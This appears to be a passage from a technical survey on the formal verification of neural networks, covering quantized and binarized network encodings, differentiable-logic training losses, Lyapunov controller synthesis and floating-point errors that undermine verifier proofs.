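(define-fun y () (_ BitVec 17)
  (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 17)) (_ bv0 17)
  (ite (bvsgt t (_ bv96 17)) (_ bv96 17) t)))
```

Extending the inputs to 17 bits leaves enough room for any sum of two products of 8-bit numbers. `bvashr` shifts the sum four places to the right, which divides it by 16 and rounds down. A full query defines every neuron this way.

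Even for a quantized network, the formula has to match the device's rounding. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the rescaling step as rounding towards zero, but they encode it as a right shift, which rounds negative numbers down. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the sum is −21. Dividing by 16 gives −1.3125, which becomes −2 with the shift and −1 with rounding towards zero. The neuron's output is then 3 or 4, depending on which rounding is used.

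### Binarized neurons as counting constraints

In a binarized network, the weights and inputs of a neuron are all +1 or −1. Suppose a neuron has the weights (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) and outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0.3, and −1 otherwise. If c of the five products are +1, the sum is 2c − 5, so the output is 1 exactly when c is at least 2.65, which means at least 3. With "true" for +1, this is the condition that at least three of these literals are true:

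x1,   not x2,   x3,   x4,   not x5.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translate whole networks into such constraints. Binarized networks usually also rescale each sum with real-valued constants (batch normalization), but this only moves the threshold. Rounding the threshold to a whole number doesn't change the result, because the count is a whole number. The answer is exact for the deployed network if the device's arithmetic gives the same whole-number threshold.

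A SAT solver has no numbers, so the formula must do the counting with Boolean variables. Let r(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i literals are true. Then

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)),

where lᵢ is the i-th literal. The neuron above needs 5 × 3 = 15 of these variables, and r(5, 3) is its output.

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with 500 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, about the size estimated earlier for just three binary32 neurons with 100 inputs each. When each pixel could change by one brightness level, a SAT solver settled 180 of 200 images within the five-minute limit, taking 77 seconds on average, while an integer-programming solver settled 130. On a harder set, with digits in front of photographs, the SAT solver proved robustness for 138 of 200 images when each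 pixel could change by one level, but for only 3 when each could change by up to five.

*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) presents an independent SAT encoding that computes partial sums shared by several neurons only once.

### Solvers and networks designed for each other

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) leave out the extra counting variables. Their SAT solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running count of the true and false literals in each constraint. In the example with five literals, it sets the output to true as soon as three literals are true. If the output must be true and two literals are already false, it sets the other three to true. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

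Jia and Rinard sped up solving even more by changing how networks were trained. They removed many connections, spreading the removals evenly across the layers, and penalised thresholds above 5, because a few true literals are enough to determine a neuron's output when its threshold is low. On a large network for classifying digits, the penalty reduced the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

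Their system was 338 to 2,441 times faster than an exact verifier for real-valued networks of the same architecture. They took the other verifier's times from an earlier paper, so different hardware may account for part of the speedup. Binarization also reduces accuracy. On small colour photographs, with a radius of 2/255 of the brightness range, their larger network was provably correct on 30.5% of images, compared with 45.9% for the best real-valued network in the comparison.

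Many practical networks binarize only some layers, and a pure SAT encoding doesn't suit the rest. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore added the sign function to Marabou. Like a ReLU, it has two phases, and Marabou can split on them. If the input b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the linear bounds on the output f form a trapezoid:

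−1 ≤ f ≤ 1,   f ≤ 1 − 2b/l,   f ≥ 2b/u − 1.

Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries on a fully binarized digit network when it split on sign functions, but only 218 when it split the input region. However, half of these queries had a radius of 1 or more, which covers the whole brightness range that Amir and colleagues give for the images. The more informative test used a partly binarized network for pictures of clothing, with radii of at most 0.3. Marabou solved 203 of those 300 queries, taking 9 seconds on average for an unsat answer and 22 minutes for a sat answer.

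This method is not fully exact. Marabou treats the non-binarized layers as real-number functions. It also replaces the condition b < 0 with b ≤ −ε for a small ε, so it could miss a counterexample in which b is between −ε and 0.

### A proof at one width does not transfer to another

It would be convenient if a proof for a network with many bits also covered versions with fewer bits, or the other way round. Giacobbe and colleagues show with a small example that neither is true. One path through their network computes

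h = x/2,   g = 1 − h,   y = 1.5 · g,

with a clipped ReLU after each step that changes nothing here. For x = 1.5, rounding every result towards zero gives these values:

| | Real numbers | 3 fraction bits | 2 fraction bits | 1 fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| g | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| y | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The property "y is greater than 1/4" holds with three fraction bits, fails with two and holds again with one. Giacobbe and colleagues use this path to build a classifier that is robust around one input at one and three bits but not at two. Around a different input, it is robust only at two bits.

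They then measured how often this happens on a digit classifier with 890 neurons, including its 784 inputs. They gave the SMT solver Boolector up to 16 hours per image and allowed each pixel to change by one or two brightness levels. The last four columns cover the 244 images they could settle at every width. Reluplex supplied the answers for the real-number network.

| Bits | Median time | Accuracy | Robust | Robust only over the reals | Robust only when quantized |
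|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 6 bits, a proof about the real-number network would have been wrong for a quarter of the images. Judging by the figures, the 6-bit network probably misclassifies most of these images even when the pixels are unchanged, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. At 9 bits and at 10 bits, the disagreement was 0.4%, which is a single image. Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

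A gradient-based attack designed for quantized networks wasn't a reliable substitute for the solver. At 7 bits, the attack missed about a tenth of the images that had a counterexample, though at 10 bits it missed none.

The times in the table depend on regrouping the sums. A device adds a neuron's products one after another, in a chain of up to 784 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues repeatedly split each sum in half, so that no product passes through more than about ten additions. Without regrouping, the 6-bit network took 3 hours and 25 minutes instead of 18 minutes, and every query at 7 bits or more timed out. The other three SMT solvers they tried, including Z3, failed at 6 bits with either grouping.

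Fairness, like robustness, depends on the bit width. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' maths scores, and gave the solver two copies of it with inputs that differed only in gender. The largest possible difference between the two predictions was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so ordinary testing did not reveal the change.

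### How hard is the problem in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. If so, verifying quantized networks is harder than verifying real-number networks, which is NP-complete.

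The proof starts from Boolean formulas with "for every" and "there is". A small example is

for every a there is a b such that exactly one of a and b is true.

The proof turns each variable into a word with one bit for every case of the "for every" variables. Here there are two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, so the word for a is 01. The word for b is an unknown input, and its bits say which b to choose in each case. The query then requires

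(a or b) and (not a or not b) = 11,

where the operations apply to each bit separately. The word 10 for b satisfies it, so the original statement is true.

With k "for every" variables, the words need 2ᵏ bits. The query stays short because it only has to specify this length. For k = 30, the length takes 31 binary digits to write, even though the word has over a billion bits. The words for the "for every" variables would be far too long to write out, so small networks produce them.

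This construction has little bearing on 8-bit networks. When the words are short, a counterexample is a short certificate, so the problem for 8-bit networks is in NP, like the real-number problem. Henzinger and colleagues see their theorem as a partial explanation for why verifiers handle much smaller quantized networks than real-valued ones, but the theorem depends on words of exponential length. They also acknowledge that their properties can use bitwise operations on whole words, while most practical queries use only linear inequalities.

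The practical difficulty comes more from rounding. Reluplex and Planet rely on the network being linear once the solver has fixed every phase. The output of the quantized neuron in the 8-bit example is a staircase function with 97 levels, so fixing the neuron's phase doesn't make it linear, and these methods lose most of their advantage.

### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues also made the bit-vector encoding much faster by first computing a range for every neuron and then using the ranges to simplify the formula. Suppose that in the 8-bit example x1 lies between 40 and 48 and x2 between 8 and 12. The weighted sum is then between 268 and 456, and the value before clipping is between 21 and 33.

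- **Unused cases.** The value can't fall below 0 or rise above 96, so the formula can leave out the clipping.
- **Shorter words.** The sum fits in 10 bits instead of 17.
- **Shared multiplications.** If another neuron multiplies x1 by 26, the formula can take 13 · x1 from this neuron and shift it one place to the left. Such overlaps are common because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values.

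They tested the encoding on a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes as before. The table shows, for each encoding and SAT solver, the share of images that Boolector settled and the time those images took.

| | 2020 encoding, Lingeling | 2020 encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Radius 2 | 0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| Radius 3 | 0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
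| Radius 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |
| Median time | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |
| Mean time | 8,789 s | 3,931 s | 90 s |

The speedup of three orders of magnitude compares the medians in the first and last columns, so it includes the change of SAT solver. With CaDiCaL used for both encodings, the median fell by a factor of 560 and the mean by a factor of 44. These factors probably understate the gain, because the new encoding also settled many harder images that the old one never finished.

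Nearly all of the improvement came from the ranges and the removal of unused cases. The full method settled 318 images. It settled only 88 without the simplified clipping, but 315 without the shorter words and 316 without the shared multiplications. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the shorter words and shared multiplications create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector runs before bit-blasting.

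*Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses a similar encoding with another simplification: it sums the products for positive and negative weights separately and subtracts once at the end, so every multiplication involves only non-negative numbers. This also made the solver faster.

### Fixed-point programs and the choice of width

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, start from the source code of the network instead of its mathematical description. Their example is

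f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2) + max(0, x1 + 4·x2),

with the requirement that f be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). The real-number result is 2.745. With six fraction bits and truncation, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 and the output is 172/64 = 2.6875, which breaks the requirement. (Sena and colleagues give 2.6867, which isn't a multiple of 1/64.) If the program rounds the inputs to the nearest value instead, they become 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75. The same width can therefore give either answer, depending on the rounding.

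Their method adds variable ranges to the program, removes code that can't affect the property, and replaces functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables. It settled 52 test cases from image recognition and general machine learning, and handled networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. The group also released QNNVerifier, an open-source tool based on this approach.

A developer may also want to know how few bits are enough. *CEG4N* (2022) uses a loop to find out. An optimiser proposes the smallest widths for which the quantized network makes the same decisions as the original on a list of inputs. A verifier looks for any other input on which the two networks disagree. If it finds one, that input is added to the list and the optimiser runs again. Using more bits can break agreement, so the verifier has to check each proposal afresh.

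*Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019) instead treats weight rounding as a small disturbance and uses the solver dReal to bound its effect on the network's confidence. This can cover many roundings of the weights at once, but it doesn't model how a particular device rounds intermediate results.

Newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which have some of the advantages of small integers. For example, multiplying two 4-bit significands takes only 16 AND gates for the partial products. But a solver must again handle exponents and special values. One common format, E4M3, has no infinities, so SMT-LIB's floating-point theory doesn't match it exactly. Hardware also tends to add the products in a wider floating-point format, where the order of addition can change the result, unlike in exact integer arithmetic.

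## Logical constraints in the training of networks, from 2019

The verifiers described so far check a finished network. If one finds a counterexample, developers still have to repair the network, usually by retraining it. Constraints can also be part of training. One method turns the constraint into a penalty that training reduces. Another runs a solver during training and adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. A low penalty makes the constraint more likely to hold, but it doesn't prove anything about inputs that training never reached.

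### From a constraint to a loss

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Each step computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights a short way downhill. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate a logical constraint into an additional loss term. The term is never negative and is zero exactly when the constraint holds, so it is a representing function in the same sense as XSat's. The two translations differ only for single comparisons:

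| Constraint | DL2 | XSat |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 0 if true, otherwise ULP(a, b) |
| a < b | max(a − b, 0), plus ξ if a = b | 0 if true, otherwise ULP(a, b) + 1 |
| a = b | max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0) | ULP(a, b) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 | 1 if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | sum | sum |
| A or B | product | product |

Here ξ is a positive constant. DL2 handles "not" in the same way as XSat.

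Fischer and colleagues discuss XSat as related work. They object that its loss for single comparisons is discrete and nowhere differentiable, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based optimisation. The running network shows the problem if its output gets a trainable weight w:

N(x1, x2) = w · (max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)).

Suppose w starts at 1 and the constraint is N ≤ 0.9. At the input (1, 0) the output is w, so DL2's loss is max(w − 0.9, 0) = 0.1 and its derivative is 1. A gradient step of size 0.05 lowers w to 0.95 and the loss to 0.05, and a second step lowers the loss to 0. The ULP distance from 1 to 0.9 in binary32 is 1,677,722. Its derivative is 0, as for any ULP distance, so a gradient step would leave w at 1. XSat can work without derivatives because it searches over few variables, but a network can have millions of weights, far too many to adjust by trial and error.

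The rule for "or" works with gradients too. One of the constraints in the DL2 paper says that a photograph should show people with either very low or very high probability. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and a current probability p of 0.3, the loss is

(0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.1625.

At p = 0.3, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1 − 2p = 0.4, so training lowers p. At p = 0.7, the loss is the same but the derivative is −0.4, so training raises p. At exactly 0.5, the derivative is 0 and the constraint has no effect.

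### Training and querying with DL2

Many constraints have to hold for a whole region, such as all images within ε of a training image. For these, DL2 alternates between searching the region for an input that violates the constraint, by minimising the loss of the negated constraint, and changing the weights to reduce the constraint's loss at that input. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient-based attack that returns to the region after every step, so it can't get stuck outside, as XSat's search could at (1.4, 0.5).

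Fischer and colleagues added several constraints of this kind to ordinary training for image classification:

| Constraint and images | Accuracy without / with DL2 | Constraint satisfied without / with DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class stays likely near each image (digits) | 99.56% / 99.60% | 0% / 99.96% |
| Cars score higher as trucks than as dogs (small photographs) | 91.89% / 88.99% | 50.47% / 99.42% |
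| Outputs change at most L times as much as inputs (clothing) | 92.79% / 81.10% | 0% / 98.64% |
| Outputs between two images lie between their outputs (digits) | 98.27% / 97.60% | 17.58% / 42.19% |

The constraints held much more often, but accuracy sometimes fell considerably. Training on whole regions also took roughly ten times as long per epoch. Fischer and colleagues didn't run a verifier, so even the 99.96% figure doesn't measure how many cases were proved.

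Constraints can also replace some labels. For photographs in 100 classes, Fischer and colleagues labelled only 20% of the training set and applied constraints like the one about people to another 60%. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%. In another experiment, a network learned to predict shortest distances in 15-node graphs using only a logical description of distance. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network that learned from the correct answers.

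The same translation can search a finished network. A user describes the wanted input in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for databases. For a violation of N < 0.9 on the running network, the query would look like this:

```
find x[2]
where x in [0, 1],
      N(x) >= 0.9
```

DL2 minimises the loss over the inputs until the loss reaches 0 or time runs out. It passes simple bounds directly to the optimiser instead of including them in the loss. In one query about a 32 × 32-pixel colour image, this removed 6,144 comparisons from the loss and left 11 terms.

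Fischer and colleagues tested 18 kinds of query on networks trained on five image collections. The networks included ResNet-50, a large image classifier. Some queries looked for an image that two networks classify differently, others for an image that switches off a particular neuron. DL2 usually found a solution, typically within 40 seconds. As with XSat, reaching the two-minute limit without a solution didn't prove that none existed. The tests did, however, include networks of practical size, which the published tests of XSat and its successors don't.

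### Training against a solver

DL2's search can miss counterexamples because it only follows gradients. A solver can take its place, in a loop with these steps:

1. Train on a set of sample inputs.
2. Ask the solver for an input that violates the constraint.
3. If it returns one, add that input to the samples and go back to step 1.
4. If it answers unsat, stop.

The loop may never end, but if it ends with unsat, the constraint holds on the whole region for the real-number network.

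Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use this loop to design controllers that bring a machine back to a target state, which they place at the origin. They prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy. It is 0 at the origin, positive everywhere else, and falls as the controlled system moves. V is a neural network with tanh activations, because its derivatives have to exist everywhere. The controller itself is usually just a linear function, and the loop trains both together. The loss is the average over the sample states of

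max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x)) + V(0)²,

where V′ is the rate at which V changes along the system's motion. The solver then looks for a state x with

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε   and   (V(x) ≤ 0 or V′(x) ≥ 0).

The first condition excludes a small ball around the origin, where V and V′ are so close to 0 that numerical errors could determine the answer.

A system with one variable shows how the loop works. Suppose x changes at the rate x + u, so without the control u it drifts away from 0. Let u = −kx and, to keep things simple, fix V = x². Then

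V′ = 2x(x − kx) = 2(1 − k)x².

With k = 0.5, V′ is x², which is positive, so the solver might return x = 1. The loss there is 2(1 − k) = 1, and its derivative with respect to k is −2, so a gradient step of size 0.3 raises k to 1.1. V′ is then −0.2x², which is negative for every x except 0, so the next query has no solution.

### Satisfiable up to δ

The real queries contain tanh and often sines and cosines. Chang and colleagues use the solver dReal, which handles such functions by allowing a small error δ. For a query φ, let φ^δ be the same query with every comparison relaxed by δ, so that f(x) ≥ 0 becomes f(x) ≥ −δ. dReal gives one of two answers:

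- **Unsat** means that φ has no solution. This answer is exact for the formula over real numbers.
- **δ-sat** means that φ^δ has a solution. The original φ may have none.

If φ has no solution but φ^δ does, dReal may give either answer.

In the example with k = 1.1, let δ be 0.01. If ε is 0.25, the relaxed query requires x² ≥ 0.24, where V′ is at most −0.048. This is below −0.01, so dReal must return unsat. If ε is 0.01, the state x = 0.1 has V′ = −0.002, which passes the relaxed test V′ ≥ −0.01. dReal could then return this state as a counterexample, although V′ is negative there. Chang and colleagues therefore make δ much smaller than ε. A spurious counterexample only adds a sample to the training set, so it can delay a proof but cannot produce a false one.

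They tested the method on four systems (the times appear to be in seconds):

| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |

The regions from which the system provably returns to the target were several times larger than those for a standard linear controller. The proofs for the last two systems are weaker because dReal ran into numerical problems, and Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training had converged. All four proofs also exclude the ball around the origin, which had a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 in the final checks.

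Later work varies the loop. *PolarNet* (2026) builds part of the requirement into the network by allowing V only one critical point, a point where all its derivatives are 0. At any other critical point, V′ would also be 0, which would break the Lyapunov condition. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the first of two training stages stops once fewer than 1% of the sampled states violate the condition and the set of counterexamples stops growing. This stopping rule is sensible, but meeting it doesn't prove that the condition holds.

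### One specification for training and proof

A team that trains, verifies and then reasons about a larger system may need to write the same constraint three times, in three languages. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language that replaces these with a single specification. Vehicle can translate it into a loss for training, into queries for a solver such as Marabou, and into a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people. For N ≤ 1 on the running network, the main part of the specification would be roughly

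```
@network
N : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

inBox : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
inBox x = 0 <= x ! 0 <= 1 and 0 <= x ! 1 <= 1

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x . inBox x => (N x) ! 0 <= 1
```

where `!` picks an entry from a list. Users can also write constraints in physical units, although most networks read rescaled inputs. A body temperature of 38 °C, for example, might enter the network as 2 if the training data have a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The specification includes this conversion, so nobody has to repeat it by hand. The first complete example was a controller that keeps a simulated car on the road, which the Vehicle paper itself describes as a toy scenario.

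### A controller for antibiotic doses

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply Vehicle to a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network computes a dose every 12 hours from the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs, and they trained it on simulated treatments of 50 patients.

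The goal was to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. Marabou can't prove this directly, since it checks one run of the network and the concentration follows exponential curves. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on a single dose that is linear in the network's inputs and output:

current concentration + dose × K ≤ safe limit.

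K is the highest concentration that one unit of the drug causes in a given patient. If the limit is 20, the current concentration is 15, and each 100 mg adds at most 1, the network may give no more than 500 mg.

Marabou checks this condition for every permitted input. The proof assistant Rocq then checks a proof, by induction on the number of doses, that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit however many doses are given. If the concentration is within the limit when the network chooses a dose, the new dose can't push it over. The doses are far enough apart that the previous one has already passed its peak, so the contribution from older doses keeps falling.

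This division of labour overcomes a real limitation of network verifiers, but the result depends on several assumptions:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without a certificate. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof.
- The Rocq proof covers patients in general, but K depends on constants that the user enters before Vehicle creates the queries. Patients with different constants need a new Marabou run.
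- The body is modelled as a single volume of fluid, and the total concentration includes only the controller's own doses. Any drug already in the blood at the start is missing from that total, though the argument could probably be extended to include it.
- Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A network that always gave a dose of 0 would also satisfy the safety condition.

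Marabou supports only ≥ and ≤, but the negation of "≤ limit" is a strict inequality. Sirman and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a slightly stronger one that uses <, whose negation is ≥. When the concentration is at the limit, no positive dose can satisfy the new condition, and their network always outputs a positive number. So for concentrations in the top 1% of the range, they require only that the dose be below a tiny threshold, and they count any dose below it as no dose.

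The study describes itself as the first to use Vehicle's whole pipeline, but it leaves out training with a logical loss. The network learned only from the simulated doses. The study is therefore good evidence for connecting a solver to a proof assistant, but doesn't show whether a constraint loss helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* notes that VNN-LIB 2.0 can express nonlinear operations, so the need for a linear condition may become less restrictive, although a solver still has to support those operations.

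### Different logics, different gradients

DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which are rules for turning formulas into losses. Others come from fuzzy logic, where a statement has a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, examine how their derivatives behave. Suppose two conditions both have a truth value of 0.2:

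- Łukasiewicz logic gives "A and B" the value max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0. Both derivatives are 0, so training can't improve either condition.
- Gödel logic takes the smaller value. If one condition is slightly truer than the other, only the less true one gets a derivative.
- Product logic multiplies the values. Both derivatives are 0.2, and they shrink further as the conditions become less true.

DL2's sum gives each violated condition its full derivative, but repeating a condition doubles its weight. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can be unaffected by repetition and by how conditions are grouped while still always responding to both conditions.

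The loss also has to guide the search for counterexamples. In the running network with w = 1, N is 0.6 at the input (0.8, 0.2), which satisfies the constraint N ≤ 0.9. DL2's loss and its derivatives are therefore 0 there, so a search that tries to increase the loss can't move towards the counterexample (1, 0). The loss N − 0.9 is −0.3 at this input and has the same derivatives as N, which lead the search straight to (1, 0).

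Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, uses signed losses like this. A negative loss means that a comparison holds with some margin. For "A and B" it combines the two losses a and b as

(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ),

which approaches the larger of the two as p grows. With a = 1, b = −1 and p = 1, the result is 1.13 and the derivatives are 0.88 and 0.12. Most of the effort goes into the violated condition, but the satisfied one still counts.

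The sign of the combined loss matches the truth of the formula only in the limit of large p. The rule for "or" is −(1/p) · log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ). If both conditions fail by 0.1 (a = b = 0.1) and p is 1, the loss is −0.59, which is negative although neither condition holds. A low loss can therefore be misleading even at the one input where it was computed during training.

### Verification after training

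Studies that test the trained networks only with attacks tend to report large gains. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer a gliding drone. One constraint required similar outputs for similar inputs near the desired path. The network violated this constraint in every attack when trained without a logical loss, but withstood 72% of the attacks when trained with DL2 and 94% with fuzzy logic. The average error in the steering output rose about fivefold with DL2 and sixfold with fuzzy logic. According to the paper, such methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

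In the 2026 QLL study, Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, attacked them, and then added the missing check by running Marabou on a sample of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The property was local robustness with a radius of 0.2. In the table, STL is a signed loss that Varnai and Dimarogonas developed for signal temporal logic. The figures are averages over five training runs.

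| Loss used in training | Accuracy | Withstood attack with the same loss | Withstood attack with the QLL loss | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
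| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | (same attack) | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Under attack, the network trained with Gödel logic looked robust on 94.7% of images, yet Marabou found counterexamples for 99.6% of the sample it checked. The attack failed because it used the training loss, which gave it no useful derivatives. With the QLL loss, the attack came close to Marabou's result. A team that reuses its training loss for testing can therefore badly overestimate robustness, and a stronger attack would reveal much of the problem even without a verifier.

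QLL clearly does better here, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The comparison may also be unfair to DL2. Flinkow and colleagues search for counterexamples by increasing the loss of the constraint, which has no derivatives where the constraint holds. DL2's original procedure decreases the loss of the negated constraint. At (0.8, 0.2) that loss is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and its derivatives lead towards (1, 0).

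The results for other constraints were mixed:

- **Clothing and footwear.** For a network that must not confuse the two groups, Marabou proved 97.4% of cases after training with the best QLL setting, 31.0% with DL2 and 19.0% without a logical loss. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.4% with QLL.
- **Minimum score.** When the correct digit's score only had to stay above a fixed threshold, QLL and STL both reached 93.4%. This doesn't prevent misclassification, because another digit can still score higher.
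- **Dice.** Photographs of a die can't show two opposite faces. When the network had to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair, Marabou proved only 14.7% of cases with QLL and 3.2% with DL2, compared with 6.2% without a logical loss. The test set had just 68 images.

Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, and they have no theorem connecting a particular loss value to satisfaction of the constraint. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) also says it is unclear which logic suits training best.

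*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls translating a property into a loss the weakest way to train for it. Certified training offers stronger guarantees by computing the loss from bounds on the outputs over the whole region instead of from single inputs. In the running example, where the network has weight w, simple ranges give N ≤ 2w on the box, so the loss for N ≤ 0.9 is max(2w − 0.9, 0). When this loss reaches 0, the ranges prove the property for the real-number network. But that requires w ≤ 0.45, while the property already holds for w ≤ 0.9, so the training limits the outputs to half of what the property allows. Certified training also supports fewer kinds of property than a differentiable logic, and most of the work on it concerns robustness.

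## Rounding errors that invalidate real-number proofs, from 2020

Certified training, like most of the verifiers in earlier sections, gives proofs about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Rounding can undermine such a proof in two ways. The verifier rounds its own calculations, so it may accept a false statement about the real-number network. The deployed network also rounds, so it may violate a property that a verifier has correctly proved for the real-number network.

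A network with a single ReLU shows how far apart the real-number network and the deployed one can be:

r = max(0, x + 2²⁴),   y = r − 2²⁴,   with x in [0.5, 1].

Over the real numbers, y = x, so the property y ≥ 0.5 holds. In binary32, x + 2²⁴ lies between the neighbouring numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and rounds to 2²⁴ for every x in the range. The deployed network therefore outputs 0 for every input, and the property always fails. A verifier could correctly prove y ≥ 0.5 over the real numbers, but the proof would not apply to the deployed network.

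A verifier therefore needs one argument that it is sound for the real-number network and another that it is sound for the deployed network. Many fast verifiers guarantee neither kind of soundness, because they calculate in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and ignore rounding in the network.

### False proofs from MIPVerify

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). MIPVerify writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. It passes the MILP to Gurobi, which works in binary64 and doesn't guarantee exact results.

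Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. They ran both in binary32 with five different convolution routines from the machine-learning library PyTorch. From each data set they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust, then looked for counterexamples in three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify's verdict is about to change. At the final setting MIPVerify still reports that the network is robust, but lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less changes the answer.
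2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

Random changes work in step 3 because, at this scale, rounding affects the output more than the change in the input does. Jia and Rinard checked that no ReLU had switched phase, so the fluctuations came from rounding alone.

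| Convolution routine | Digits: counterexamples for 32 images | Photographs: counterexamples for 32 images |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. MIPVerify gave one verdict per image regardless of which routine ran the network, so the differences between the rows come from rounding in the network. Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate, did worst. Gurobi's errors may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes, because a counterexample in binary32 need not be one for the real-number network.

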